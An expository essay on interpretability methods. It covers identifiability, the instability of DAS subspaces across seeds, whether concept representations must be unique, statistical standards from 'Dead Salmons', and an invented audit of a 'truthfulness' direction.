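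### What identifiability theorems require

Causal representation learning studies when data are enough to identify the hidden variables that produced them. Its theorems typically assume that variables c₁, c₂ and so on generate the observations through an unknown function, and they give conditions under which a method can recover these variables, apart from their order and scale.

Assuming that the hidden variables are independent is not enough to identify them. If two independent variables have the same Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, their joint distribution looks the same after any rotation, so no amount of data from that distribution can reveal the original axes. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) explain in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that identification usually requires observations under several different interventions on the hidden variables.

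Sparse changes, which affect only a few variables at a time, can provide this information. Suppose that a hidden state is c₁a + c₂b, where a and b are fixed vectors. If only one variable changes within each pair of examples, all the differences between paired hidden states lie along a or b, and these two lines identify the vectors up to scale. If both variables always change by the same amount, every difference lies along a + b, and the differences cannot be used to tell a and b apart. Joshi and colleagues describe sparse shift autoencoders, a method that uses paired examples in this way. They warn that if sentiment and topic always change together, the method will not recover either one separately.

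A counterfactual dataset can supply part of what these theorems require. The investigator can choose pairs that change one property of the text at a time, but a single change may alter several variables in the hidden state, just as making a regular noun plural changes both its number and its final letter. Some attributes also cannot vary independently. For example, a city's continent cannot change without its location changing.

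Independent variation in the data also does not guarantee that a subspace can separate two variables. Latitude and longitude are less correlated in RAVEL than country and continent, yet multi-task DAS could not isolate them. The theorem for sparse changes would allow their vectors a and b to be at any angle, whereas a DAS swap uses orthogonal projections. If a and b are not at right angles, swapping the component along a also copies some of the change along b.

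These theorems concern how variables produce states, not how later layers use those states. In the three-neuron network, the differences between states identify (1, 0, 1), which includes the disconnected neuron. Recovering a group of variables also does not establish whether a causal hypothesis still holds after the remaining changes of coordinates. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) studies which changes preserve the hypothesis, but it takes the groups and the hypothesis as given, whereas DAS has to find the group.

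### Does the model or the constraint choose the subspace?

The main objection to all these constraints is that they may select a solution by convention. In the three-neuron network, a penalty on unnatural states selects (1, 0, 1)/√2, while differences in every dimension would select (0, 2, 1)/√5. A reward for the largest effect selects a third direction, and someone who prefers individual neurons would choose neuron 3. Runs that share a constraint may therefore agree because of the constraint.

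Part of the disagreement comes from the requirement that projections be orthogonal. Grant and colleagues describe a more general form of DAS that allows any invertible matrix. For a single direction, the edit can then be

h_b + a bᵀ(h_s − h_b), with bᵀa = 1.

Here b determines how much to copy, and a determines where to add it. With a = (1, 0, 1) and b = (0, 2, 1), the edit measures the state along b, the direction the output responds to, and changes it along a, the direction in which ordinary states vary. Ordinary DAS has to use one direction for both. The general form allows two, but it has twice as many degrees of freedom and so needs more evidence to identify a solution.

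A reasonable reply to the objection is that constraints lead to testable predictions. Suppose a new kind of input gives the three-neuron network the state (5, 1, 5), and the output is 7. Copying from this state into the state (1, 0, 1) along neuron 3 or (1, 0, 1)/√2 gives an output of 5. Copying along v gives 6, and copying along (0, 2, 1)/√5 gives 7. The directions worked equally well on the old inputs but lead to different predictions for the new one.

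Researchers have to state in advance which prediction is right. If they claim that the direction determines the whole output, the answer should be 7. If they claim that it carries only the number x, the answer should be 5, because the extra activity in neuron 2 represents something other than x. Choosing between these claims after seeing the result would make the right answer a matter of convention again.

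The test should also involve something that the constraint did not train. For multi-task DAS, an investigator could leave timezone out of the isolation loss and check whether changing a city's language leaves its timezone unchanged. RAVEL already contains one result of this kind. Huang and colleagues compared five supervised methods with different training objectives, only two of which trained for isolation, and all five had difficulty separating the same pairs of attributes. A convention built into any one objective would not easily explain that agreement.

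## What instability implies for claims about the model's concepts

Variation across seeds, ranks and training pairs gives a sceptic a short argument against treating a learned subspace as the model's representation of a concept:

1. To call a subspace the model's representation of a concept is to say that other subspaces are not.
2. Other subspaces pass the same tests equally well.
3. Passing those tests is the only evidence for the claim.

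If all of this holds, the claim has no support. It could still be true, since the model might use one of the equally successful subspaces, but an investigator would have no reason to choose that one over the others. The premises need checking case by case. At the last hidden state, for example, repeated runs returned almost the same direction, so a sceptic would first have to find a different direction that works as well.

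### Must a representation be unique?

Nobody regards P and PQ as rival representations, because every interchange gives the same result with either. An investigator could likewise treat subspaces that differ only in idle directions as one class and make the claim about all of it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on statistics in interpretability, recommends reporting such a class whenever the evidence does not single out one member.

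In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) apply a similar idea to algorithms. They treat two algorithms as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. To test this, they wrote six algorithms for checking whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10, and generated 100 networks for each. A score based on the similarity of the networks' hidden states averaged 0.43 among the four algorithms that sort the numbers, but 0.01 between those four and the two that count them. So evidence can separate one class of solutions from another even if it cannot identify a single solution within a class.

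However, a class gives little information about location if its members have nothing in common except passing the test. In the three-neuron network, v and neuron 3 both work for every input, but they are at right angles. Reporting both is honest, but it doesn't show where the network holds the number.

When the recovered subspaces overlap, an investigator can limit the claim to the part they share. *Invariant Atoms* (2026) reports that repeated searches for directions related to meaning recovered subspaces with a similarity of 0.81 to 0.89 in seven models, although it does not claim strict identifiability. The runs started from the same subspace, which makes agreement more likely. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) finds that unstable features in sparse autoencoders rarely recur across seeds, but the subspace they jointly span does. Investigators who respond this way accept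 that a representation should be unique and look for a smaller subspace that meets that requirement.

A more direct reply is that a representation need not be unique at all. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives four conditions that together are enough for an internal state to represent a feature:

- The state carries information about the feature.
- The system can use that information.
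- Using it enables behaviour related to the feature that withstands small changes in circumstances.
- The state plays a causal part in the mechanism behind that behaviour.

More than one state can meet all four conditions. In the earlier example, where a layer copies the subject's number from one direction to another, both directions could represent number if later layers read both. An investigator who found one of them would have found a representation of number, and the existence of the other would not count against that finding.

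Even if a representation need not be unique, not every subspace that can be patched successfully is one, because the causal condition still excludes some candidates. For example, a patch along v works by activating neuron 2, which is zero in every ordinary run and so plays no part in how the network normally copies its input.

### Do the alternatives pass equally well?

Subspaces with equal IIA can fail on different pairs of inputs. To find these differences, *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) scores each pair separately and then looks for sets of inputs within which every interchange succeeds. Muratore and Mathis add that IIA compares only the final outputs, not the hypothesis's other variables or how they depend on one another.

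Finer measures than a classifier's average score may also distinguish steering vectors. Venkatesh and Kurapath added random unit vectors orthogonal to their steering vectors and found only small changes in the classifiers' average scores. In a separate test, they measured the change in the logits, the scores from which a model computes its next-token probabilities. For truthfulness in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, steering moved the logits by a distance of 113, and adding an orthogonal vector as long as the steering vector moved them by a further 118.

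The orthogonal vector seems to disturb the output about as much as any other vector of its length. Venkatesh and Kurapath still regard the orthogonal vectors as less disruptive than random ones, because replacing the steering vector with a random vector moved the logits by 166. But the replacement also removes the steering vector's own effect. If the removal and the addition move the logits at right angles, we would expect a distance of √(113² + 118²), or about 164, which is close to the measured 166. The classifier tests did not match the vectors' lengths, so they do not show whether a classifier would miss a change as large as the one the orthogonal vector caused here.

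New interventions can distinguish explanations that no amount of ordinary data could. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example with an input X that is 0 or 1, two internal nodes A and B that both copy it, and an output that is 1 if either node is 1. The output still equals X if we keep only A and set B to zero, or keep only B and set A to zero. Preferring the smallest explanation does not help us choose between these two explanations, because they are the same size and A and B play the same role in the network.

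If we set A to 1 when the input is 0, the output becomes 1, but an explanation that contains only B predicts 0. The corresponding test on B rules out the explanation that contains only A. The explanation that includes both nodes is consistent with both tests, so the two apparent rivals are each part of it. An interchange at A alone also shows that both nodes matter, since it can turn an output of 0 into 1 but cannot turn 1 into 0 while B is still 1.

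*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) reports a larger case, in which networks learned a task about coloured digits from up to 60,000 images. They made no errors on new images of the same kind, but when an intervention changed one variable at a time, their answers disagreed with the intended rule half the time because they had learned to rely on colour instead of shape.

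This reply does not rule out every alternative, because no finer measure of the output can distinguish v from neuron 3. The many perfect mappings in the tiny logic-gate networks raise a similar concern.

### Is a successful intervention the only evidence?

More interventions of the same kind may do little to distinguish between candidate subspaces. In the three-neuron network, deleting either the component along v or neuron 3 reduces the output to zero for every input. The weights are more informative, because they show that neuron 2 receives nothing from the input.

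There is good evidence that layer 8 of GPT-2 matters for the name-completion task, although it does not identify a single direction there. Wu and colleagues found that the IIA for name position was about 11% in the hidden state entering the layer, 48% in the output of its attention heads and 69% in the state leaving it. When they retrained DAS on the attention heads, leaving out one at a time, IIA fell most without head 6 or head 10. Earlier work using other methods had linked both heads to the position signal.

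Probes fitted to the hidden states test whether the information is present, but their results need a suitable baseline. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that sentiment probes beat guessing at every layer of BERT. However, they did not do significantly better at any layer than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. Part-of-speech probes did significantly better than this baseline only at the middle layers. A model's input vectors already contain a good deal of information about words, and some of it survives a pass through random layers.

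Even a probe that performs well shows only that the information is available. Yetman adds that a failed probe is weak evidence that the information is absent, since a different probe might have succeeded. A probe may also detect a property that tends to accompany the concept rather than the concept itself.

Transfer is harder to dismiss as an artifact of the training data. If a direction trained on English sentences also changes verb agreement in other languages, it must depend on something more general than the English training pairs. But other directions might transfer equally well, so investigators should test several solutions on the new data, not only the best one. Whole-state patching provides a different kind of evidence because it involves no trained subspace that could vary with the seed.

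The third premise is true of any study that reports only a high IIA, but not of the careful studies that combine these kinds of evidence.

### Five claims, from weakest to strongest

How much damage instability does depends on the claim. Investigators often move between the following five as if they were the same.

| Claim | What has to be true | Variation that would undermine it | Variation that would not |
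|---|---|---|---|
| This edit controls the output | the edit changes the answer as predicted on the stated inputs | failure on new pairs of the same kind | another seed, rank or layer that works as well |
| Information at this site suffices for control | copying part of the source's state here is enough to change the answer | success only on the training pairs | different subspaces across seeds or ranks; success at other layers |
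| The model uses this site | ordinary runs pass the information through here | inputs for which patching the whole state here has no effect | different subspaces across seeds or ranks; success at other layers |
| This span carries the variable | ordinary runs store the variable in this subspace, and later layers read it there | seeds or ranks that share no effective core; new pairs that favour a correlated variable | different idle directions; a different subspace at another layer |
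| This direction is the concept | one direction accounts for everything the model does with the concept | a different direction from a new seed, layer or dataset; a need for higher rank | a change of sign |

DAS provides direct evidence for the two weakest claims. Wu and colleagues similarly say only that a perfect IIA shows the hypothesis is faithful to the network's behaviour under the interventions the investigator performs. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* states explicitly that even exact agreement between a network and a hypothesis under corresponding interventions does not show where the network represents each variable.

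Whether the model uses the site depends on what happens in unedited runs. Whole-state patching is better evidence of this than DAS, which often has an effect at sites where copying the whole state has none. But whole-state patching can also have no effect at a site the model uses, if another site holds a copy of the same information.

Showing that a span carries a variable also requires checking what the span contains. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) proposes a condition called encapsulation, which says that projecting the hidden state onto the subspace should preserve all the information about the concept. The converse condition, that the rest of the state should contain none of this information, may be too strict. For example, regular English plurals end in "s", so a direction for the final letter also contains information about number, even if the model never uses that direction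 for agreement.

Even if every run returns the same direction, that direction may not be the concept. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) points out that the best direction for detecting a concept need not be the best one for steering. Suppose the average hidden states for English and Chinese text differ by 2 along each of two axes. Within each language, the states have a standard deviation of 4 along the first axis and 0.5 along the second.

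The second axis separates the languages well, with their averages four standard deviations apart. The averages are only about one standard deviation apart along the line that joins them, but moving along that line turns an average English state into an average Chinese one. The best detector is about 44 degrees from this steering direction, and the example gives no reason to call one of them "Chinese" rather than the other.

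### Useful edits and the demand for uniqueness

Méloux and colleagues consider that uniqueness may not matter. On a pragmatic view, an explanation is good if it helps people predict and control a model, and several incompatible explanations may do this equally well. Méloux and colleagues see the dispute over dormant pathways partly in these terms, since a DAS direction can be an inaccurate description of a mechanism and still be useful for changing the output.

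Venkatesh and Kurapath make a similar distinction for steering. Their vectors reliably changed the models' behaviour, so they describe the limitation as "representational, not functional". Someone who wants a more polite chatbot can use any vector that works. For safety, however, they argue that people should not trust alignment methods based on steering vectors without constraints beyond behavioural tests.

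One difficulty for the pragmatic view is that two edits can be equally useful on current inputs but have different effects on new ones, as directions in the three-neuron network did once a new kind of input activated neuron 2. Control can also require knowing about other edits that work. For example, deleting a piece of information from a model requires finding every usable copy, and one successful edit does not show that there are no others.

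*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* suggests a compromise, which is to test candidate models until all the survivors predict the same output for every intervention that changes at most a chosen number of variables. An investigator can then predict the effects of those interventions without knowing which candidate is right. For DAS, an investigator could keep several successful subspaces and rely only on the predictions they share.

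Those who demand a unique explanation want to know how the model actually works. Méloux and colleagues attribute part of this demand to a human preference for a single coherent account, which is not evidence that one exists. They also cite the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which assume different underlying entities but predict the same experimental results. This comparison is reassuring only for subspaces that give the same results on every possible input. If two subspaces have equal IIA on a few hundred pairs, another test may still distinguish them.

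If uniqueness does matter, choosing the simplest explanation is not enough to secure it. Méloux and colleagues found several equally simple explanations in their experiments, and they question whether one extra node is reason enough to reject an entirely different explanation. They suggest a stricter use of causal abstraction, in which an explanation must account for all of the network's states and justify anything it leaves out. For a rank-8 subspace in a model with 4,096 dimensions, this would mean giving causal evidence that the other 4,088 dimensions do not matter. They also recommend testing an explanation against several criteria.

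### What *Dead Salmons* proposes

The title of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* comes from a 2009 neuroscience experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found voxels, small regions of the scan, that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The analysis had tested many voxels without correcting for the number of tests.

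The paper argues that interpretability can fail in four ways. First, an estimate may vary with the seed or the sample. Second, even the best available explanation may fit badly. Third, several incompatible explanations may fit equally well. Fourth, the quantity measured may not be the one the claim is about. Low overlap between DAS runs could come from the first or the third. Citing a high IIA as proof that the model uses a subspace is an example of the fourth.

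The paper treats an explanation as a simplified model used to answer questions about a network. A task consists of a distribution of questions, a set of admissible explanations and a measure of error. For DAS, each question is what the network will output after a given interchange, the admissible explanations are ways of aligning the hypothesis with subspaces, and an error is a wrong prediction. IIA is one minus the average error. The task is identifiable if the explanation that minimises this average is unique up to agreed symmetries.

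This leaves investigators free to choose what they want to explain. Once they have chosen, there is an objectively best explanation, whether or not they can find it. Realists, who think a network implements one particular algorithm, need identifiability too, because their evidence has to single out that algorithm. Pragmatists still need baselines, since a method can appear useful without having found anything.

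The paper's recommendations translate readily to DAS:

- State the task: the model, site, rank, input pairs and rule for counting a success.
- Report how much error remains. A low IIA means that no subspace found by the search supports the hypothesis well.
- Work out whether the evidence fixes one subspace. If it does not, report the class, for example as a shared direction together with the directions that vary.
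- Give the uncertainty, by resampling the pairs and repeating the training with other seeds, datasets and analysis choices.
- Compare the result with suitable null models, such as networks with random weights in every layer or in one block, randomly rotated hidden states, shuffled labels or partly trained versions of the model.
- State whether the claim is descriptive, predictive, causal or mechanistic, what it assumes and which alternatives remain.

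The comparison with null models can be a formal test. The investigator runs the whole method on B null models and counts how many score at least as high as the real one. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of null models that score at least as high) / (B + 1).

With B = 20, the smallest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048. For DAS, this would mean running 20 extra searches, which is practical when each one needs only a few hundred pairs.

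Different null models test different things. A comparison with random weights in the layer-8 MLP would have raised doubts about the GPT-2 direction there, because DAS found an even more effective direction in a random MLP. But even if a subspace outperforms those found in every null model, other subspaces in the real model may work equally well. Restricting the set of pairs does not help distinguish them, because two subspaces that agree on every pair in a set also agree on every pair in any subset. Richer interventions can help, although according to the paper, nobody knows in advance which ones will separate the candidates in a large network.

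### An invented audit of a "truthfulness" direction

In this invented example, an investigator studies a model with 4,096-dimensional hidden states. Each prompt is a statement about a city followed by "This statement is", which the model completes with "true" or "false". The base and source statements always differ in truth value, so a successful edit has to change the answer.

| Check | Invented result |
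|---|---|
| Five seeds at rank 8 | IIA of 0.88 for each |
| Average overlap between the five subspaces | 0.15 |
| One direction trained separately | IIA of 0.86 |
| Share of that direction's squared length inside each rank-8 subspace | 98% |
| New pairs whose source statement contains "not" | IIA of 0.24 |
| The model's own accuracy on statements with "not" | 95% |

The low overlap of 0.15 barely weakens claims about the model's concepts, because the subspaces from different seeds share the direction that matters and differ mainly in directions that have little effect. If two rank-8 subspaces share one direction and the other seven are random, the expected overlap is (1 + 49/4,095)/8, or about 0.13. If the runs all start within the same 250 principal components, it is (1 + 49/249)/8, or 0.15. The separately trained direction produces nearly the whole effect alone and lies almost entirely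 inside all five subspaces, whereas a random direction would have about 0.2% of its squared length in each.

The poor transfer is a more serious problem. The model classifies the new statements correctly, so errors on them don't explain the low IIA. In the training statements, truth always coincides with an association between the city and the country, so the direction may encode that association instead of truth. Negation separates the two. "Rome is in Italy" is true and "Rome is not in Italy" is false, but Rome and Italy are associated in both.

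A pair with "Paris is in Spain" as the base and "Rome is not in Italy" as the source would help to show whether the intervention copies the truth value or the association between the city and the country. Both statements are false, so copying the truth value should leave the answer as "false", while copying the association should change it to "true".

Real truth probes have failed in a similar way. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes probes whose accuracy fell from over 80% on common facts to between 40% and 60% once the data included negations. Under the paper's standards, a belief-like representation must be accurate, be coherent across negations and other logical combinations, work uniformly across subjects, and guide the model's output. The invented direction arguably meets the last requirement, because editing it changes the answer,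 but it fails the coherence requirement.

For simple statements about cities, the investigator can still claim that editing any of the five subspaces controls the output, and that information at this site is sufficient for control. To find out whether the model ordinarily uses the site, the investigator still needs to patch the whole state there.

Each rank-8 span could still carry the truth value despite the low overlap, because the spans differ mainly in directions that add little to the effect. The results on the new pairs do undermine this claim, since the spans may carry the association instead. The shared direction is a reasonable candidate for carrying some variable that matches truth in these statements, if whole-state patching also works.

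The new data disprove the claim that the direction is truthfulness, and would do so even if all five seeds had returned identical subspaces. The label is also too strong, because truthfulness usually means a tendency to assert what is true, while the experiment concerns how the model classifies statements.

A sensible next step would be to train on statements with and without "not". If one direction then worked for both, the investigator could test it, without retraining, on statements about arithmetic or people.
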